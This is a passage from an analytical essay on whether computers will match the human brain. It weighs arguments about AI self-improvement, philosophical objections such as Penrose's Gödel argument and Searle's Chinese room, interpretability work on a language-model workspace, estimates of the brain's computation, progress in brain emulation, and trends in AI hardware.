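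He also points out, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself on its own. This is weak evidence, because no single brain has designed an airliner either, yet large teams of engineers have. Self-programming machines could also work in teams, and a language model starts with a good deal of human culture because it learns from what people have written.

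Chollet's argument therefore depends on whether surroundings limit machines as much as they limit people. Games are a good test because a machine can learn them without any new human data. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, and the rules determine which copy has won. EA Crux Project's *Self-Improvement and Recursive Enhancement* lists Go among the games in which this method has produced systems better than people. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, without studying human games. It didn't need centuries of accumulated Go culture, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Chollet's claim. But it still needed surroundings to learn from, in this case a board and a set of rules, which a computer can reproduce perfectly millions of times.

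Some programming work is similar, because a computer can run a new version of a program and measure by itself whether it is faster. It has no quick way to find out whether a drug is safe. Even in AI, Lambert points out, people do not always find a model more productive when it is more accurate on paper. So Chollet's argument is weakest for the work where self-programming starts, and gets stronger as the work depends more on slow feedback from the world. That is a reason to expect the speed-up to be uneven, but it does not show that there will be none.

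More recently, Chollet has said that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish, according to a 2026 essay by the journalist Derek Thompson. Both statements could be true even if research sped up considerably. In the example above, programming could become instant without any researcher losing their job.

The need for supervision may also be shrinking. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, saw a Google experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help. They still criticised Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and Google had not defined what counted as human help.

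### AI as normal technology

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who made that criticism, call their own view AI as Normal Technology. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. Their main premise is that AI changes the world when people use it, not when someone develops it. Developers first turn a new method into products, then individuals learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models. Developers built them into code editors, and individuals began to use those editors to make simple apps.

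Each stage has its own speed limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a 2025 guide to their view, they therefore say that recursive self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence. Their argument depends on outside limits restricting the building of powerful AI as well as its use, but much of their evidence concerns use. For example, they report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. Such evidence is of little help in predicting when a brain-equivalent computer will arrive, because one that never left its laboratory would still fulfil the forecast.

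They also concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. A year later Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen, but people use the term loosely, so he may have meant something different.

This view matters more to the forecast where developers need people to use one version before they can build the next. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken so long partly because developers need field trials to gather data for training the next generation of software. If each generation takes a year of programming and a year on the road, even instant programming would only double the pace.

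AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make such limits irrelevant. For driving, this would mean models that need far less practice on the road. That is possible in principle, since people learn to drive in weeks or months. But the machines would have to discover how to learn that quickly, and until then they would still need the year on the road.

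## The case that some brain functions are beyond computers

People who doubt the speed-up can still accept premise 1, that computers can perform all the functions of the brain. Critics who reject it give different reasons. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computation can reproduce human mathematical understanding. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skill depends on having a body and growing up among other people. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could give all the right answers without understanding any of them.

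### Gödel's theorem

Mathematicians prove statements by applying rules to axioms, which they accept without proof. If the axioms and rules are exact enough for a machine to follow, logicians call them a formal system. A formal system is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction in it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a moderate amount of arithmetic contains at least one true statement that nobody can prove within the system.

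Gödel did this by constructing, for any such system S, a statement that amounts to "there is no proof of this statement in S". If S contained a proof of it, the statement would be false, and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S proves only truths, it contains no proof of the statement, which makes the statement true but unprovable in S. This statement is known as the Gödel sentence of S. Adding it to the axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence.

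The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives his argument roughly as follows.

1. Any machine that proves truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot prove its Gödel sentence.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
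4. So the person is not that machine, or any other machine that someone might propose.

The usual reply is that premise 3 is too strong. A person can see that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true. But Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that the machine can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that the system is consistent. This may be possible for a short list of axioms, but not for a system as complicated as a brain.

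People seem to have similar limits. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can assert it consistently, but Lucas would contradict himself if he did. That hardly shows that Lucas has a different kind of mind from everyone else.

### Penrose's argument

Penrose gave two versions of the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In one, he claims that people could check whether a system that captured their own reasoning was sound, meaning that it proves only truths. They would recognise its axioms as true and its rules as valid, since they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a whole brain is not written as a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can always translate it into one, but the translated rules may be as hard to understand as the original program.

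Penrose (1996) considers the other version more important and complains that nearly all his critics missed it. Suppose someone shows a mathematician, Ana, a formal system F.

1. Ana supposes that F captures all her methods of proof.
2. She trusts those methods to lead only to truths, so she concludes that F is sound.
3. She adds her supposition to F as an extra axiom, which gives a larger system, F′. If the supposition is true, F′ is sound too.
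4. She concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and that F′ cannot prove it.
5. But she used only her own methods and the supposition, and F′ contains both. So F′ can prove it after all.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her methods. The same reasoning works for any other system, so no computer captures them.

Chalmers finds this much harder to answer. With help from Daryl McCullough, he traces the contradiction to step 2. Suppose Ana is certain that she never believes anything false, and she considers the sentence "Ana does not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would believe something false, so she concludes that she does not believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself. Her certainty about her own soundness is enough to produce the contradiction, whether or not she is a computer.

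Penrose answers that Ana can safely trust herself if she considers only statements that some particular computation never stops. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 one by one and stop if it found one that was not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop. Penrose describes an imaginary reasoner that believes all the true statements of this kind and no false ones, and can consistently trust itself about them. But his reasoner is not a computer. If Ana is a computer, a sentence about what she believes is a statement about a computation, so the problem returns and she has to give up her certainty. The argument therefore depends on whether people have guaranteed knowledge of their own soundness, and Penrose has not shown that they do.

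Another objection is that real mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose replies that they can correct them, and that he is concerned with what people could understand in principle. He grants that it may seem reasonable to think actual mathematicians are computational even though the ideal they aim at is not, but asks how they could then get anywhere near that ideal. This is a large concession for the forecast, because a brain-equivalent computer has to match real people, with limited memories and lifespans, and Penrose has not named a job that they do and a computer cannot.

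He also argues that natural selection could not have produced a program able to do advanced mathematics, because our ancestors had no use for it. He thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computational. But a general ability to learn could be computational and still have helped our ancestors for the same reasons.

If Penrose is right, the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. He suggests a process involving quantum gravity in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Ordinary quantum effects would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate those, though often extremely slowly. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls the argument about Gödel "a thoroughly dead horse" and treats the idea that the brain is a quantum computer as a completely separate issue.

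The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis also said that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it", in a 2013 interview that the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted as *The brain is not computable*. His reason was that the brain's most important features come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells, and he compared it to the stock market. But a system can be unpredictable and still be computable. A weather simulation can produce realistic weather even though it cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. A brain-equivalent computer likewise would not have to predict what any particular person will do next.

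### Bodies, growth and other people

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued against the idea that intelligence consists of applying rules to facts. He thought people rely on a background of skills and habits that nobody could write down in full. For example, they recognise a chair partly because they have bodies that can sit and live among people who sit on chairs. A programmer who tried to list all the relevant facts would also need rules for when each fact mattered, and then more rules for applying those rules.

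This was a good objection to the programs of the time. As late as 2006, Scientific American's *Electric Thoughts?* used the question "Where is Sue's nose when Sue is in her house?" to show how much background knowledge computers lacked. A rule that answered "in the house" could give the wrong answer for Sue's backpack, which she might have left somewhere else. Language models now handle such questions easily without being given rules for them. They learned from text written by people who have bodies, and that text seems to supply much of the common sense that Dreyfus thought a machine without a body would lack.

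In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that even a neural network that learns from experience would need a humanlike body, needs and emotions to generalise as people do. This is more plausible for physical and social skills than for answering questions. A machine can learn a lot about tennis from books, but it needs something like an arm to practise a serve, and robots still lack much of people's dexterity. The computer scientist Stevan Harnad argues that a computer must connect its symbols to the world through sensors such as cameras before it can understand them. But engineers can give a computer a camera and an arm, so neither argument shows that these skills are permanently beyond computers.

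Growth and learning are also central to Bray's doubts about copying the brain's workings. In *Brain vs. Machine*, he calls it "fatuous" to represent a synapse, a connection between neurons, with one line of code, because each synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein and grows or shrinks as a person learns. But he was optimistic about machines' performance. In 2011 he thought they could match people at any specified intellectual task within a decade, which proved too early. He made an exception for awareness, which he said nobody knew how to give them.

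### Searle's Chinese room

In Searle's best-known argument, a person who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a large rule book. People outside send in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, follows the rules and sends back other symbols. The answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but the person has no idea what any of them mean. Searle says a computer running a program is in the same position.

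He later put the argument as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A program works only by manipulating symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The room is supposed to establish premise 3. The standard reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, do everything in their head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics reply that the person's head would then contain two systems, one that understands Chinese and one that doesn't. Each side assumes what the other denies, so we can't tell from the example alone which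 is right.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a simpler machine that stores every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its replies. It could pass for a person, but Scientific American reports his view that it would have the intelligence of a toaster. This shows that the right behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. But nobody could build the machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if only a tiny proportion made sense, there would be far too many to store. Any real machine that converses well must therefore do something cleverer than look up replies, though this does not settle whether it understands.

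Searle's argument does not imply that the computer will fail at anything. He assumes from the start that the room answers perfectly.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn answered Searle with a thought experiment, which Chalmers later developed.

1. A surgeon replaces one of a patient's neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did.
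2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the patient behaves as before.
3. The surgeon does the same with the next neuron, and continues until only chips are left.
4. If each chip runs a program, one sufficiently large computer could run all the programs together.

The conclusion that the patient would still talk, work and recognise friends depends on step 1's assumption of a perfect chip. Penrose would say that no computer chip can do what the neuron does, and Bray would ask how the chip reproduces a living cell's growth. If it copied only the fast signals, the patient might chat normally after the operation but never form a memory of it. So the experiment shows only that if computers can perform the functions of each part of the brain, and the parts are connected in the same way, they can perform the functions of the whole.

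Whether the patient still feels anything is less clear. Pylyshyn pointed out that, if Searle was right, the patient would keep speaking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Chalmers considered two ways experience might disappear. It might vanish when the surgeon replaced one particular neuron, which would give a single cell a strangely large role. Or it might fade, so that halfway through, the patient sees a pale pink while sincerely describing a bright red. She would be alert and rational, yet wrong about almost everything she felt. Chalmers found both so implausible that he concluded the experience would probably remain.

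Searle suggested that the patient might go blind and, to her horror, hear her own voice say that she could see. But her horror would be a new thought, and nothing in the chips' activity would have changed to produce it. Chalmers's conclusion is therefore more natural, though it rests on what seems plausible. If he is wrong, nobody could find out by talking to the patient, because she would give the same answers either way.

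### A workspace inside a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test an idea from neuroscience called global workspace theory. The theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised systems that mostly work in parallel and without awareness. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other systems. The person can then report it and reason with it.

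Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to see which words are active inside a language model and swap one for another. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged over a thousand texts so that the pattern would not depend on one context. When they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

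In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active of these patterns left the model fluent, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. This resembles the division in people between deliberate thought and automatic skill. Anthropic was studying its own model, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on another one.

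Language models only partly resemble the brain's workspace. Dehaene and Naccache note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that signals in the brain's workspace keep circulating, while those in a language model pass through its layers in one direction for each piece of text. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are not yet convinced that the patterns found in the model form a single workspace, as they explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The researchers chose these patterns because they influence later words, so their wide effects are less surprising.

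Even an exact likeness would not settle whether the model feels anything. Block distinguishes access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to be in that state. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have evidence only about access consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness is nothing more than this access. If they are right, a machine with the right kind of workspace would be conscious. Others think consciousness requires something else.

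Butlin and colleagues explain why the theory cannot easily decide this. Scientists developed it by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, and both kinds occur in living brains. If experience needs living cells, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks it may, these comparisons would not reveal it. The model's descriptions of its own experience are little help either. They became flatter when Anthropic's researchers removed the workspace patterns, but so did its descriptions of an imaginary person's experience.

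Supporters of "biological computationalism" think the way brains compute gives them something computers lack. *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) summarises their three claims. The first is that brains combine separate events, such as a neuron firing, with continuous changes in chemistry and voltage. The second is that brains' hardware and software are inseparable, because processing information changes the neurons that process it. The third is that brains' need to save energy shapes how they work. The article largely agrees, but it doubts that saving energy matters for consciousness and says that a complete simulation of a brain would probably be conscious too. Computers can also approximate continuous changes, as they do in weather forecasts. So the first two claims may show only that simulating a brain takes a lot of computing power, not that a computer can't do the same work.

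### Which objection would make the forecast false

When "brain-equivalent" refers to performance, the forecast is false if people use an uncomputable ability in some task. Self-programming would not help, because a program that rewrites itself is still performing a computation. The argument from Gödel's theorem gives little reason to believe that people have an uncomputable ability.

Dreyfus's objection would limit the forecast to computers with bodies and enough experience, and might mean it comes true later. Bray's objection counts only against copying the brain's workings. If Searle or Seth is right, a computer could do every job a person can do and still feel nothing. Anyone who counts conscious experience among the brain's functions would then have to call the forecast false.

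## How much computing the brain does

Even if a computer can in principle perform every function of the brain, it must be fast enough to be useful. Premise 2 of the argument is that computers will be fast enough, and testing it starts with estimating how much computing the brain does. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Scientists disagree about how the brain works, but much of the spread arises because some estimates are for the computing needed to do the brain's job, and others are for the computing needed to simulate its parts.

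### Moravec's calculation

Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and engineers have written robot vision programs that do a similar job. About a million output cells carry signals from the retina to the brain, and each reports on one patch of the image, for example that it contains an edge or something moving. Moravec estimated that the retina processes ten images per second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So matching the retina takes

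1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his estimate for the retina by that factor gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second, the 100 million MIPS in his forecast.

Because the calculation only multiplies, an error in any of these numbers changes the answer in proportion.

| Assumption | Moravec's value | Alternative | New answer |
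|---|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 10 | 20 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Instructions per detection | 100 | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Brain compared with retina | 100,000 times, by size | 1,000 times, by number of neurons | 10¹² |
| 1,000 instructions, and scaling by neurons | | | 10¹³ |

The figure of 1,000 comes from Moravec's own numbers, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. It isn't obvious which way of scaling is better. A large neuron with many connections may do more work than a small one, which favours scaling by size. But much of the brain's bulk is wiring that mainly carries signals, and this favours counting neurons. The retina may do more than detect edges and movement, in which case 100 instructions are too few.

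Moravec found some support for his estimate in chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had not measured that fraction separately. If the brain's true figure were 10¹⁵, Kasparov would have been using about a three-hundredth, which is almost as plausible.

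### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how much computing the brain does. He relies most on modeling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to do the tasks the brain does. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses. A simple estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second and by the amount of computation each spike requires.

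The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each and one spike per second, which gives 10¹⁵. Bostrom assumed half as many connections, but 100 spikes per second and five bits of information in each, which gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Most of the difference comes from the spike rate, and Carlsmith thinks many authors have set it too high. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

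Another method, used by Moravec, is to scale up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. Recent neural network models of retinal cells suggest higher estimates than Moravec's, though Carlsmith considers them weak evidence.

Physics provides a rough upper limit on the brain's computing. According to Landauer's principle, a computer must spend at least a tiny, fixed amount of energy whenever it erases a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 10²² erasures per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to need more FLOP/s than this kind of limit allows.

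The remaining method compares how much information the brain moves with how much computers move. AI Impacts estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by assuming that the brain has the same ratio of calculation to communication as some existing computers. Carlsmith reports this range but did not check it. AI Impacts also collects other people's estimates in *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and an efficient program might need much less. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more willing than their colleagues to accept low estimates.

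### How much detail to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy a brain at different levels of detail. They multiplied the number of parts by the operations per part and by the number of updates per second. For a model that tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons, this gives

10¹³ connections × 1 operation × 100 updates per second = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

A model of the electric currents inside each neuron divides the brain into about 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each takes 1,000 operations to update and needs 10,000 updates per second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. Tracking every molecule would take 10⁴³. The totals rise quickly because smaller parts are more numerous and change faster, so a computer has to update them more often.

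A model of individual neurons that fire spikes falls between the averages and the currents. Sandberg and Bostrom put the computing it needs at 10¹⁸, although Carlsmith points out that their inputs seem to give ten times as much.

In 2007 Sandberg and Bostrom asked experts at a workshop in Oxford how much detail an emulation would need. Most chose a level between individual spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each cell. Simulating the chemistry takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, ten million times as much as simulating the spiking neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the first emulations may need more detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know what can safely be left out. Simulating a body and its surroundings would add comparatively little, on the order of several hundred trillion FLOP/s.

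### Inside a single neuron

Part of the disagreement is about how much computing one neuron does. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total passes a threshold. But most of those signals arrive on branches called dendrites. Besides carrying signals to the cell body, dendrites can combine them in complicated ways and even produce spikes of their own. In recordings from rats, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body.

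Carlsmith uses an example to show why this might not matter much. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 signals. Adding them takes 1,000 operations, and he allows another 10 for the threshold, making 1,010. Suppose instead that the signals arrive on ten branches of 100 each, and each branch applies its own threshold. The branches take 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 operations, and the cell body takes another 20 to combine their results. The total is 1,120, only 11% more than without the branch thresholds.

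The example assumes, however, that the computer handles every connection at every moment. Most synapses are silent most of the time, so a simple model that calculates only when a spike arrives would need less computing. Adding the branches to that model could multiply the work by 100 or 1,000 if they need updating every thousandth of a second even when little is happening.

David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how complicated a neuron is by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In a 2020 preprint, they reported that a good imitation required a network with seven layers of 128 units each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The complexity therefore seems to come largely from what those receptors do in the dendrites.

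Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. With one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons, the whole brain would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate. He gives several reasons to doubt that the brain needs so much. Beniaguev's team thought that a smaller network could probably do the same job. They were also trying to predict the neuron's voltage and spike timing very precisely, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Finally, something that takes a lot of computing to predict, such as a hurricane, need not be doing useful computing itself.

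### Doing the job or simulating the parts

A locust jumps out of the way when something rushes towards it. Researchers think that one of the neurons involved uses the chemistry and electricity of its branches to work out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. Simulating the chemistry and electricity would take a great deal of computing, but a program could do the three calculations directly.

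Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the brain's calculations. His figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that each do the work of a group of about a thousand neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate the brain's parts, so their larger figures do not contradict his.

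The table compares these estimates with the speeds of four computers. Nvidia announced the B200, an AI chip, in 2024, and El Capitan, an American supercomputer, became the world's fastest that year. All speeds are approximate. The chips' speeds are for the less precise arithmetic common in AI, which is faster than the more precise arithmetic used to measure the supercomputers.

| Estimate or machine | Operations per second |
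|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ |
| V100 chip (in use in 2020) | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith, plausible range from the brain's mechanisms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| B200 chip (2024) | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Fugaku supercomputer (2020) | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| El Capitan supercomputer (2024) | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
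| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, currents inside neurons | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The lower estimates apply to a computer that only has to match the brain's performance. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single B200 would be fast enough, and El Capitan exceeds the top of his plausible range. Simulating the currents inside every neuron would take about five million B200s, all running at full speed.

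The computer would also need enough memory. Moravec guessed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of spiking neurons needs 8,000 terabytes, because it also has to record which neurons connect to which. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every connection in a large brain simulation he ran. He didn't have that much, so his program had to recompute the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

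### How far emulation has come

Computing speed is not the main obstacle to copying a brain, or researchers would have copied the smallest ones long ago. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm yet behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of the worm could reproduce particular behaviours.

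Researchers have made faster progress with the fruit fly since they mapped the wiring of its entire brain. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested how much of a fly's behaviour follows from its wiring alone. They built a model of 172,433 neurons from a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord. Each model neuron simply adds up signals and fires at a threshold. They took the neurons' settings from an earlier model and trained nothing. They connected the network to a simulated body by two fixed rules: smells and approaching objects make the sensory neurons fire, and the firing of the leg neurons determines how the body walks.

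Twenty simulated flies explored nine arenas containing 32 sources of smell, many of them behind walls. On average, they reached 95% of the sources. Flies whose neural connections were shuffled, with each neuron keeping the same number of connections, reached only 18%. A fly that wandered at random reached about 7%. This is good evidence that a wiring map contains much of what a fly needs to find its way to a smell.

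The same experiment also revealed gaps in the map. Before adding the body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known functions, and seven met the criteria the team had set in advance. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through an electrical connection that the map does not include. In the model, the signal did not get past the giant fibre until the researchers added a connection by hand. Some other neurons had the expected effect only when the rest of the network had background activity.

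The model also responded wrongly to smells. An odour activated 68% of the cells that store memories of smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and the cells stayed active after the odour had gone. The researchers had to weaken one class of connection to 15% of its original strength to get a realistic response. The simulated body's rule for walking could only produce forward steps, so the researchers could not tell whether the neurons that make a real fly walk backwards worked correctly in the model.

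None of this takes an especially powerful computer. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly network of 166,700 neurons running on a single reconfigurable chip. The difficulty is finding out what to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Without such recordings, researchers often have to guess how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds.

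Larger brains are also expensive to map. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, of the cost of mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million, and having people correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would add $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent maps of young zebrafish at about $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

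Some teams have run simulations nearly as large as a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. But they used simplified neurons, and most models also leave out chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. The simulations also could not reproduce anyone's memories or skills, because nobody has mapped a human brain's wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits at this scale are memory and the speed of the links between chips, rather than the speed of calculation.

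This slow progress counts against Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain, but much less against a brain-equivalent computer of a different design, which would not need a map of the brain.

### Finding the program as well as running it

All the estimates so far are for running a finished program. Unless researchers copy a brain, they must first train the program, which takes far more compute with today's methods. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games during training, according to Carlsmith. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

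If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 18 years. A thousand B200 chips at full speed could do that much in just over three days. If the brain does 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the same chips would need nine years. But these times apply only to a program that learns as efficiently as a child, and nobody knows how to write one.

A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Moravec observed that human genes contain only a few billion bits, far too few to list the connections among 100 billion neurons. So people must inherit something more compact, such as a rough layout and some good ways of learning. Finding even a compact design could take an enormous search.

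There is no agreed way to measure that search. One illustration starts from Moravec's limit of 10¹⁸ survival experiments. If each experiment were a housefly's brain running for a day, at his figure of 10⁸ instructions per second, the total would be about 10³¹. If each were a mouse's brain running for a year, at a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate for people, the total would be about 3 × 10³⁷. Both figures leave out the computing needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. But engineers might need far fewer attempts, because they can choose what to try next, while evolution depends on random changes. The mouse figure is nearly fourteen powers of ten above the figure for one childhood, whereas Carlsmith's plausible range for running the finished program covers only four.

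## Whether computer hardware will keep growing

Even if one modern AI chip is fast enough to run a brain-equivalent program, hardware growth still matters, because finding that program could take far more computing than running it. Growth matters even more if the brain does as much computing as some of the higher estimates suggest.

"Hardware scaling" can mean growth in the number of transistors on a chip, the computing power a dollar buys, the total stock of AI chips, or the compute used in the largest training run. These four quantities grow at very different rates and have very different limits.

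### Four growth rates

In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noted that the density of transistors doubled every 12 months, and a decade later he changed this to about 24. This trend, known as Moore's law, has since slowed. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 has 21 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, while its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion on two pieces joined together. The number of transistors per product therefore doubled about every two years, but the number per piece of silicon doubled only about every three.

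In Scientific American, Kurzweil listed designs he expected to take over when Moore's law ended, including carbon nanotubes, computing with light, and cubes with thousands of layers of circuits. None of these has replaced ordinary silicon in AI chips, although manufacturers now stack memory chips about a dozen high.

Price-performance has grown faster than transistor counts. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the AI computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, more slowly than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001. The comparison is rough, because his figures were for whole computers and Epoch's are for chips' maximum speed, but it shows no sign of the acceleration he expected.

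Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. By Carlsmith's central estimate, these chips could do as much computing as 20 million brains. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

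The computation used in the largest training runs has grown fastest, by about five times a year since 2020. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 800 times what a brain does in its first 18 years by Carlsmith's central estimate.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per piece of silicon (Nvidia) | 1.26 times | 3 years | 2017–2024 |
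| Computing power per dollar | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
| Total stock of AI chips | 3 times | 8 months | 2025 |
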